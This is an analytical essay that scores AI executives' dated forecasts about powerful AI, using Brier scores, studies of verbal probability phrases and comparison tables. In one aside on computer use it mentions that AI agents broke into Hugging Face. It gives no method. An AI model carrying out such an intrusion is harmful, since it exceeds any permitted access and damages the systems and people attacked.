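The first forecast, which Amodei made to Patel, sounds like a prediction of roughly human-level AI within two to three years. When they met again in early 2026, Patel told Amodei he had been right. But Patel also felt "unsatisfied", because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of office work. The forecast came true as worded, but the automation that made it interesting didn't follow. Patel concluded that it would be more useful to ask which jobs an AI could do.

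Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, defined powerful AI by what it could do. He wrote that it could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, so 2026 was the earliest date he considered plausible. Five months later, in its submission to the White House, Anthropic treated that date as roughly the expected one.

Amodei was more cautious than the company in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations that same month. The period he thought most likely began two years later, in March 2027, about when the company's ended. After Amodei's forecast about code, Ryan Greenblatt advised trusting Anthropic's formal documents more than Amodei's remarks, but for the AGI date, the bolder claim was in the formal document.

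In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that the essay had said "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he had written. He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off "by a year or two". When Patel pressed him for a date, he gave one to two years, or perhaps one to three, as "more like a 50/50 thing". He had been more confident in March 2025, when he gave a 70% to 80% chance of reaching Nobel level by March 2029, which is about when those three years would end. The comparison is imperfect, because the later estimate was for a country of geniuses, which has to do more than match a Nobel laureate's intellect. He also told Patel he had "very high conviction" it would happen within a few years.

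He was most confident about the long term, giving powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. Later in the interview, he raised this to 95% or 99%. His remaining doubt came partly from possible events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He also had a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He thought end-to-end coding, where tests can check the result, was only one or two years away.

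Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it really expected a country of geniuses so soon. Spending is often better evidence of a forecaster's beliefs than interviews are. Amodei answered that the revenue might arrive one, two or even five years after the technology, and that a company which bought a trillion dollars of computing for 2027 and was off by a year would go bankrupt. This explanation is reasonable, so Anthropic's caution is weak evidence about when he expects the technology. It does show that he wasn't willing to risk the company on his forecast of when the revenue would arrive.

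The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing still places powerful AI in the future. It describes systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and run for weeks with little or no human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. This standard seems slightly higher than the one in the White House submission, which required only matching or exceeding Nobel winners across "most disciplines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI so that Anthropic doesn't lose to rivals.

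So Amodei restated the date with less confidence, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have withdrawn it. A scorer should still use the March 2025 wording. If "expect" meant 70% and powerful AI hasn't appeared by 31 March 2027, Anthropic will score 1.6 bits worse than a rival who said 10%. With the 50% that Amodei mentioned a year later, the gap would be only 0.8 bits, but almost half of the time to the deadline had passed by then.

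### Scoring a definition with four parts

The definition in the White House submission combines four abilities, so a forecast based on it comes true only if one system has all four. If each ability has an 80% chance of arriving on time and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they always arrive together, it is 80%. The real chance is probably in between, since the same improvements in models help with several of the abilities. Listeners tend to overestimate it, because a detailed list makes a forecast sound more plausible.

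If three of four predicted abilities arrive, the prediction shouldn't count as three-quarters correct. Judging each ability separately is still worthwhile, because it shows how far away the full set is and what is missing.

**Intellect at the level of Nobel Prize winners.** The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had worked on with an internal version of Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

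They checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is the same as that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified it on his own computer. By 25 November, other Anthropic researchers had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). Anthropic had an interest in good news, since its shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, but that hardly matters because anyone can run the check.

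It is less clear how much of the achievement was Claude's. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Even so, a system that can do this is working at or above the level of leading mathematicians on some problems.

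"Most disciplines" is a much bigger claim. In AI research, the papers that agents wrote in the summer failed expert review, and in biology, the best-known discovery credited to Claude is in dispute. Marcus wrote in September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges he proposed at the end of 2024, and that it still couldn't write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. He was grading his own challenges, and he wrote before the Riemann proof, though the proof doesn't affect his point about the novel.

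**Use of every computer interface that people use.** In early 2026 Amodei named computer use as one of the things holding back deployment. He said Claude's score on OSWorld, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but that reliability still had to improve. If a job takes ten such tasks in a row and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole job succeeds less than 3% of the time. Scores have probably risen since then. Agents that broke into Hugging Face can evidently use computers well, but an attack succeeds even if only one attempt in a thousand works, and an accountant has to be far more reliable than that.

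**Work that lasts hours, days or weeks.** Models clearly manage hours. METR measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model in March. Agents can also work for days, but people can't yet rely on the results. When agents had six days to write a research paper by themselves, they kept working but repeatedly made poor decisions. The Riemann work took around six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*, but Alpöge guided it, so it doesn't show that Claude can work for weeks "autonomously", as the definition requires.

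**Control of physical equipment.** The submission requires only "the ability to interface with the physical world", and under the 2024 essay's definition, powerful AI needs no body of its own but must be able to control existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. LeCun's self-driving car is therefore a harder test than the definition sets. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person, but that also tests more than the definition requires. On a weak reading, any agent that can write code already meets this condition, because it can send commands to a machine that accepts them. A stricter reading would require the agent to run an unfamiliar experiment from start to finish and notice when a sample has spilled, and there is much less public evidence about whether agents can do this.

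### Is powerful AI nearly here?

People who think the definition is nearly met can make a good case. Intellect sounded like the hardest part, and AI has now proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. The remaining gap is mostly reliability, which has been improving quickly. For example, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on the longer research tasks nearly tripled between March and October. A company's internal models might also be months ahead of the ones it sells, as the version of Claude that Alpöge used suggests.

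The opposing case is that mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches, keep the one that works and learn from it. Most professions have no comparable check. Patel said he still hires people because, although a model does "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking good clips from a transcript, he can't teach it to improve over the months as he could a person. Anthropic's list doesn't include learning on the job. Amodei thinks models may not need it, because they can read a million words at once and pick up what they need. If he is wrong, a system could pass all four tests and still disappoint, as the conversational model of 2023 disappointed Patel.

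The disagreement is about whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. Amodei said in early 2026 that he could already see this happening and was "almost" sure it would be enough. The evidence since then is mixed, with extraordinary results in mathematics and weak ones in open-ended research.

Amodei also suggested a simpler test. He told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it", and that it was "very clear" that "we don't have that now". He said this in early 2026, but Anthropic's prospectus still described powerful AI as a future development, and a company about to sell shares had a strong reason to announce powerful AI if it had built it.

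As of 4 December, the forecast has not come true. A charitable reading could relax the physical requirement and accept hours instead of weeks, but the forecast still specifies "most disciplines" and "all" interfaces, and so far only one discipline and some interfaces qualify. The forecast will most likely miss its end-of-March date on both readings. It could be a near miss, though, and it looks much more likely to come true within the margin of a year or two that Amodei allowed.

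### The dates that stay open

Altman's forecast that AGI will "probably" arrive during the current presidential term runs until 20 January 2029. In September 2025 he told the newspaper Die Welt that in "another couple of years" it would be "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans can't make alone, and that this would feel like superintelligence (Fortune (2025)). In a September 2026 interview quoted by Marcus, he said that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short-term path to superintelligence, and that now "it may happen". These accounts of what he expected in 2025 seem to conflict, unless he doesn't consider a couple of years short-term.

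Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that "this now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years", or by 2028. The word "now" implies that he had kept the same date as it approached, whereas Musk mostly moved his date later as time passed.

Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was "probably like 3-5 years away", which puts it in 2030 at the latest. His standard is the highest of the three, because the system has to invent hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". One of his examples was that it should "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", so Claude's proof of the existing one doesn't meet his standard.

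## How vague wording changes a score

Altman and Hassabis both used "probably" when giving their AGI dates, without saying what odds they meant. Anyone scoring those dates first has to turn the word into a number, and researchers have known since the 1960s that people choose very different numbers for the same word.

### What people hear in "may" and "likely"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers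 ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent responded with a chart that assigned odds to five phrases, from about 93% for "almost certain" to about 7% for "almost certainly not". He put "probable" at about 75% and treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for it. He gave no odds for "may", "might" and "could" because he wanted to keep them for important events whose chances nobody could estimate.

Altman's sentence about agents combined "We believe" with "may". Kent discussed a similar pair, "we believe it likely". If each expression meant 75%, the two taken literally would multiply to about 56%, which hardly any writer intends. Kent therefore thought readers should ignore "we believe" and go by the other expression. In Altman's sentence that leaves "may", which doesn't specify a probability.

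Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article printed after Kent's, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to test how far they agreed on what such words mean. The analysts most often took "probably" to mean a 75% chance, and 90% of them answered within ten points of that. They also largely agreed on "may" (about 50%), but not on "might", "could" or "possibly". For "expect", the verb in Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, their most common answer was 80%, but only 64% of them came within ten points.

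The largest recent set of answers comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which more than 5,000 people assigned numbers to 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the figures in the table.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Could happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
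| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Will happen | 100% | 91% to 100% |

People disagreed most about "realistic possibility". Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that official British guidance defines it as a 40% to 50% chance, so the median participant's estimate was above the official range. The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated native English speakers, and the general public may answer differently.

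The probability people assign to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. Mellers and colleagues report that most people took "a good chance" of being assaulted to be more probable than "a good chance" of rain, and that the severity of an event and how often it usually happens both affect the number people assign. These quiz answers are therefore only a rough guide to what senators understood when Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" from biological weapons.

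### How vague forecasts escape refutation

Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, thinks prominent commentators benefit from this confusion. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), he said they had learned the art of "appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a vivid future without giving its conditions, date or likelihood, so the audience remembers a bold prediction that nobody can check. The Youth Times' *If You Say Something Is "Likely"* (2018), reprinted from Harvard Business Review, explains that if the event happens, the speaker can say "I told you it would probably happen", and if it doesn't, he can point out that he only said "probably".

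Vague wording can make a prediction hard to mark wrong. In 2010 Boskin, Cogan and colleagues, a group of economists and investors, wrote in an open letter that the US Federal Reserve's planned asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Four years later, reporters asked the signatories about the letter for Bloomberg's *Fed critics say 10 letter warning inflation still right* (2014). The historian Niall Ferguson referred them to a post in which he had told readers to "note that word 'risk'" and "the absence of a date", and had added that the risk still existed. Amodei also used the word "risk" in his warning about biological weapons, but he gave a period of two to three years, so scorers know when to check it.

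### Probability, scope, threshold and deadline

A prediction can be vague about its probability (Altman's "may see"), its scope (Amodei's "the code"), its threshold (Altman's "materially change") or its deadline (Altman's "another couple of years" for AI that makes discoveries beyond human reach).

In the formula for the Brier score, a vague probability makes *p* uncertain. A vague scope, threshold or deadline makes the outcome *o* uncertain, even if the forecaster states an exact probability. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that Apple's iPhone would get "any significant market share". That is a definite probability, but Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, notes that he didn't say which market he meant or what share would be significant.

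A confident forecast can also lack a date. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, said the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran". *O poder de previsoes precisas* (2015) reprints part of a New York Times article in which Tetlock and a co-author call this forecast too open-ended to disprove.

Vague deadlines usually do the least harm, because eventually every plausible date has passed. Wark's respondents took "next few years" to mean three, four or five years, but they would all have agreed that it was over after six. By next summer, it won't matter whether Anthropic's "early 2027" ended in March or May. Time doesn't settle a vague threshold, however, and people could still be arguing in 2040 about whether agents "materially" changed the output of companies in 2025.

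### How far the score can move

If an executive says that something "may" happen within a year, one listener might take this to mean a 30% chance and another 70%. At least nine in ten of Kucharski's participants would have thought 70% too high for "may happen", but a listener could easily take "We believe we may" to mean 70%.

| Reading of "may" | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
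|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

Whether or not the event happens, the score is 0.09 on one reading and 0.49 on the other. Even if we use only the 20% to 60% range that most participants chose, the score for an event that doesn't happen is anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36.

An executive who can choose afterwards what probability his wording meant will always score 0.09. A calibrated forecaster who gives each event a 90% chance averages the same score, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. So someone who knows nothing, but says "may" and explains later what he meant, can match a forecaster who is right nine times out of ten.

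Vague outcomes have a similar effect on a whole record. Suppose an executive has made 12 dated claims, of which 3 were hits, 5 were misses and 4 are too vague to resolve. If a scorer drops the last four, the hit rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. This assumes that the vague claims would have come true about as often as the clear ones, and nobody can check that. If the scorer keeps them, the hit rate can only be bounded:

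$$\frac{3}{12} = 25\% \;\le\; \text{hit rate} \;\le\; \frac{3 + 4}{12} \approx 58\%.$$

The executive may therefore have been right a quarter of the time or more than half the time. A rival with 5 hits and 7 misses was right 42% of the time, so we can't tell which of the two did better.

Calculating the best and worst possible scores can still settle some questions. Assuming the executive gave each claim a 70% chance, his average Brier score would be 0.26 if all four vague claims came true and 0.39 if none did. Somebody who said 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly better than the executive's best possible score.

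### Four ways to handle a vague claim

The simplest method is to drop vague claims and score the rest, but this rewards vagueness. If the executive had also worded two of his five misses too vaguely to score, the scorer would have dropped them, and his hit rate would have risen from 37.5% to 50% even though he knew no more about AI.

Scoring a claim under both a strict and a charitable reading keeps it in the record and shows how much depends on interpretation. But it produces two verdicts, and the speaker's admirers and critics will each quote the one they prefer. If the scorer uses the same probability for both readings, a hit can also score worse than a miss. Altman's forecast about agents was a miss on the strict reading and a hit on the charitable one. If "may" meant 40%, his Brier score is 0.16 for the miss and 0.36, a worse score, for the hit. The charitable version was much easier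 to fulfill, and a sensible forecaster would have given it perhaps 90%. That would make his score 0.01, but it would barely set him apart from other forecasters, because nearly all of them would have said the same.

A scorer could instead ask independent judges to set the probability and the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. If the judges don't know who made the claim, they won't be tempted to go easy on a speaker they admire. The most famous claims are impossible to disguise, though, since anyone who follows AI will recognize the one about 90% of the code. Judges also disagree, as Kent's colleagues did about a sentence they had written together. Averaging their answers would show what a typical listener heard, but that depends on who is listening. The policy officers in Wark's survey consistently heard lower odds than the analysts did.

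Language models could judge many predictions at low cost, but they don't interpret probability words quite as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in a summary of 20 studies of people. Asking for explanations made each model's answers more consistent but increased the disagreement between models. A model may also recognize a well-known quotation as easily as a person would.

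The harshest method is to count vagueness as a fault. A scorer could treat every unresolvable claim as a miss, which would give the executive 25%, or could score each one 0.25, as if he had said 50%. Some evidence suggests that vague forecasters throw away useful knowledge. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The objection to this method is that some vagueness is honest. Kent kept "possible" for cases where the evidence supports no estimate, and a scorer who penalizes such wording pushes speakers to invent numbers or to keep quiet about dangers they can't quantify.

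For company heads, the fairest compromise is probably to publish the hit rate on clear claims next to the share of claims that nobody could resolve. Writing "37.5%, with a third unresolvable" avoids counting vague claims as false while showing readers how many claims the rate leaves out. With enough claims, one could also estimate what probability a particular speaker's "may" or "likely" implies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person uses such words fairly consistently, though people differ widely from one another. If Altman had made fifty dated claims with "may" and twenty had come true, his "may" would mean about 40%. There are far too few well-known claims to do this.

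### Why precise forecasters get punished

Amodei gave a figure and a range of months for AI-written code, so people noted the deadline and judged his prediction when it passed. If he had said only that AI might soon write a great deal of the code, nobody could have marked him wrong, and by late 2026 he could have claimed to have predicted what happened. A company head who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to be vague. One signatory of the letter to the Federal Reserve told Bloomberg that the rule was to "never give a number and a date". Tetlock grants that this is rational for people who expect the world to surprise them and need to keep their followers' trust.

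Forecasters can be judged unfairly even when they give a probability. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a forecast that gave a law a 25% chance of surviving in court. When the law survived, the journalist David Leonhardt called the forecast wrong, although events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. Many people treat any probability above 50% as a promise, so they blame even a perfectly calibrated forecaster when the less likely outcome happens.

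Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, had a better reason to oppose numbers. They thought that he was giving language a bogus precision, and that readers would take away only a general impression however carefully he chose his words. Kent conceded that many readers were like that. He soon gave up on getting everyone to use his chart, and after almost fourteen years he had won only a few converts. But Friedman and colleagues' result is a good answer to the charge of bogus precision, at least for geopolitical questions, because if the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding them off would not have made the forecasts less accurate.

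Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried about these incentives when he judged Amodei's forecast. He feared that his criticism would make executives less willing to predict anything specific, so he promised to go out of his way to praise AI company heads who make meaningful short-term predictions. He asked Anthropic for predictions about the next 3 to 12 months, with fairly clear resolution criteria, on subjects that matter more than the share of code written by AI. His examples were which software tasks AI will be able to do on its own and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers.

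Greenblatt also wanted figures such as the share of code written by AI to appear in a system card, the document that a developer releases with a new model. He wanted the company to say exactly what it had counted. Anthropic has since published such figures in other formal documents, but the prospectus didn't define "contribution", which is the kind of omission he wanted to prevent. As with OpenAI's research intern, a definition is much more useful if the company publishes it with the prediction.

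Praise is a weak reward compared with the ridicule that follows a miss, and it could go to the wrong people. Musk makes many specific-sounding predictions, and praising boldness alone would encourage more of them. Praise would work better if it depended on the prediction's criteria and stated probability, and on whether the speaker plainly admitted a miss.

The State of AI Report avoids part of the problem with its fixed yearly schedule, which makes it harder to forecast only in confident years or to quietly drop the failures. It counts a forecast as "partial" if the trend was right but a condition wasn't met, for example because the event was too small or a different company was responsible.

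The success rate depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. The authors marked the ten forecasts from 2025 as 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. The success rate is 20% if only hits count, 45% if partials get half credit and 70% if they get full credit. Half credit gives a near miss more credit than a wild one, but it relies on the authors' judgment of which misses were near.

A forecaster can get the same benefit without a judge by giving probabilities for several thresholds. Amodei could have given AI a 90% chance of writing at least a quarter of the merged code at Anthropic by September 2025, a 75% chance of writing at least half and a 40% chance of writing at least nine-tenths. Each forecast would have had its own Brier score, and if the actual share had been 60%, he would have earned credit for the first two.

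### Altman's forecast with a number and a test

The article reprinted by The Youth Times shows how to make a vague forecast precise. It changes "Facebook will likely remain the dominant social network for years to come" to a 95% chance that the site will have over 2.5 billion monthly users in a year. The new version is easy to check but narrower, since Facebook could reach that number and still lose its dominance to a rival that grew faster. Anyone rewriting a forecast has to find a test that still captures what made the original interesting.

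Altman's forecast about agents in 2025 is harder to repair than the one about Facebook, because its probability, scope and threshold were all open. He could have written:

> There is a 40% chance that at least a quarter of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue will say that AI agents changed their output by 5% or more in 2025. In January 2026, an outside polling firm will ask the finance chiefs of 500 such companies, chosen at random, and publish all the results.

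The 40% is the median that Kucharski's participants gave for "may happen". The finance chiefs would still have to estimate how much of the change came from agents, but everyone would know in advance whose estimates counted. OpenAI could easily have paid for the survey. Altman could also have kept his original wording and put the number after it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment with 924 people that readers understood probability phrases much better when the numbers followed immediately in brackets, while a pop-up or a link to a table helped little.

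McKinsey's surveys suggest that the answer in January 2026 would have been no. With a forecast of 40%, Altman's Brier score would then have been 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, so an honest number would have protected him better than "may" did. But readers would also have seen that he thought agents probably would not change the output of large companies that year, and few of them can have understood his original sentence that way.

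## The cases side by side, and against other forecasters

The first table lists the dated claims in the case studies that came from a company itself or its head. Musk's repeated forecasts count as one claim, and so do Anthropic's and Amodei's dates for powerful AI. The table leaves out AGI dates that run to 2028 or later, as well as OpenAI's 2028 target, because they would only add to the open claims.

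Slip factors use the strict reading unless marked otherwise. If a speaker gave a range, the slip factor uses its midpoint. "At least" means the event had not happened by the latest evidence.

| Speaker and date | What would happen | Deadline | Hedge | Strict | Charitable | Who measured it | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI could guide untrained people to biological weapons | 25 July 2026 | "substantial risk" | Unresolved | Hit | Developers; one trial with beginners | 0.7 (charitable) |
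| Amodei, August 2023 | AI seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2026 | no figure | Hit | Hit | Nobody formally | at most 1 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | "probably" | Miss | Miss | Nobody formally | at least 1.5 |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 31 December 2025 | "may" | Miss | Hit | McKinsey; Meta | at least 1.4 |
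| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI works as a mid-level engineer | 31 December 2025 | "probably" | Miss | Probable hit | METR; Meta | at least 1.9 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 10 September 2025 | "I think" | Miss | Unresolved | Greenblatt; Anthropic | at least 4.6 (3 to 4 at Anthropic) |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | 10 March 2026 | "may" | Miss | Hit (could not miss) | Anthropic | at least 1.7 |
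| Amodei, March 2025 | A model reaches ASL-3 | 31 December 2025 | "may" | Probable miss | Hit | Anthropic | 0.2 (charitable) |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI emerges | 31 March 2027 | "expect" | Open | Open | – | – |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's AI projects | 29 October 2026 | "would guess" | Probable miss | Probable hit | Nobody | at least 1.3 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear | end of May 2030 | "could" | Open | Open | – | – |
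| Amodei, May 2025 | A one-person company is worth $1 billion | 31 December 2026 | 70% to 80% | Open | Open | – | – |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI can figure out novel insights | 31 December 2026 | "likely" | Open | Hit | Proof-checking software | below 1 (charitable) |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern exists | September 2026 | "plausible" | Probable miss | Hit | OpenAI | at least 1.2 |
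| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI can make very small discoveries | 31 December 2026 | "expect" | Hit | Hit | Proof-checking software | below 1 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of software engineers' work | 20 January 2027 | "might" | Open | Open | – | – |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most office tasks | 11 August 2027 | none ("will") | Open | Open | – | – |

Counting probable verdicts as if they were certain gives these totals:

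| Reading | Hits | Misses | Unresolved | Open | Hit rate on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2/10 = 20% |
| Charitable | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10/11 = 91% |

Six claims count as misses on the strict reading but hits on the charitable one, so the success rate could honestly be reported as 20% (strict) or 91% (charitable). The charitable figure is less informative because several of its hits were claims that could hardly fail. Of the six claims that are still open on the strict reading, four fall due by the end of March 2027. If all four miss, the hit rate will drop to 14%, and if all four come true, it will rise to 43%.

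Neither percentage measures how often the heads of AI companies are wrong. Nine of the 17 claims come from Amodei or his company and none from Hassabis, whose best-known date is 2030. More importantly, these claims are included because they became famous, so they are not a random sample of everything the speakers have predicted.

### Which forecasts people remember

Suppose an executive makes 100 dated forecasts. Eighty are dull, such as a forecast that next year's model will cost less to run, and 90% of those come true. Twenty are bold, and 30% of those come true. Her real hit rate is (72 + 6)/100 = 78%. If reporters repeat every bold forecast but only one in eight of the dull ones, the public record contains 30 forecasts, 15 of which came true, so her hit rate appears to be 50%. Someone who then lists her failures will find 15 and leave out the hits.

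In her yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor evaluated 12 predictions about 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct and the other ten false, likely false or mostly false. Most of them expected too much of AI. But she calls the collection a "convenience sample" and points out that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

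Only two of the 12 predictions came from company heads, Musk and Amodei. The others, many of them from people who post about AI online, were no better. One writer expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. One of the false predictions was Taylor's own, which underestimated AI. In this small sample, the company heads' misses look typical of bold forecasts about AI.

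Forecasts with early dates are also tested first. A forecast of AGI for 2026 can already look wrong while it is too soon to judge one for 2030, so the record of tested forecasts at any moment contains too many of those with the earliest dates. Taylor's list of predictions that people made in 2025 runs to 2050, and the later ones will take decades to count toward anyone's hit rate.

Speakers also choose which of their past predictions to mention. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview where he made his forecast about code, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that in five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and talk like human beings. All of that happened, and it would have sounded far-fetched in 2019. But this is Amodei's own recollection, and he didn't say what else they had predicted.

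He told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is small for a ten-year forecast, but a six-month forecast that runs one or two years late takes three to five times as long as predicted.

### Skill, work and revenue

Both strict hits were about what AI can do. All four settled claims about how much work AI would take over (Altman's on agents, Amodei's two on code and Zuckerberg's on Meta's projects) were misses. This only weakly suggests that company heads judge capability better than adoption, because the other four misses were also about capability. If two hits fell at random among the ten claims, both would land among the six capability claims a third of the time.

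Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has better evidence for such a gap. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. The newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed the ten forecasts in August.

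AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was the easier of her two tasks. The harder one was to write a paper that a top journal might publish. She thought AI had achieved this "in spirit", though perhaps not literally, because it still explained its proofs poorly. In practical organization, AI had progressed only about as fast as she expected. She couldn't tell whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and planning a wedding for 100 was clearly still beyond one. She expected poor reliability and judgment to be a serious handicap in a project of that size.

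Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In January, people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern, because almost everyone underestimated it, including Anthropic. Amodei said the company had planned its computing capacity for growth of 10 times a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in May. That means they roughly tripled in three months, where the plan allowed for growth of about 1.8 times. The plan wasn't quite a forecast, since the risk of overspending gave Anthropic reason to plan for less growth than it thought likely. Even so, it was a large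 error in the cautious direction, whereas Amodei's prediction about code had been too early.

So company heads don't always exaggerate. Customers began paying for AI faster than Anthropic had planned for, while the changes in companies' output that Altman described came more slowly. A firm can buy a programming agent in an afternoon but may need years to reorganize its work around it.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

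At the end of 2024, AI Digest began a survey asking people to predict AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents weren't typical of the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median answers with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
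|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
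| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, a little too high on one and too low on two. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. But even from the correct value, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, respondents who extrapolated growth of two to three times a year would have reached at most $19 billion.

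Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. Three of those questions could be settled, and all three ratings went up. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The average Brier score is (0.12 + 0.16 + 0.49)/3 = 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

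On biological risk, Amodei did better than this group. His remark about ASL-3 came true if read charitably, while the median respondent thought OpenAI would probably not raise its rating. But Amodei knew his company's test results and had a say in its decision, so his success shows the value of inside information more than superior judgment.

Cotra took the same survey and came third out of 421 forecasters. By her own account in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she was too optimistic on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she registered her forecast. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, which was off by almost half. If such a highly ranked forecaster could miss by that much on a one-year question with a clear definition, we should expect some large errors from company heads.

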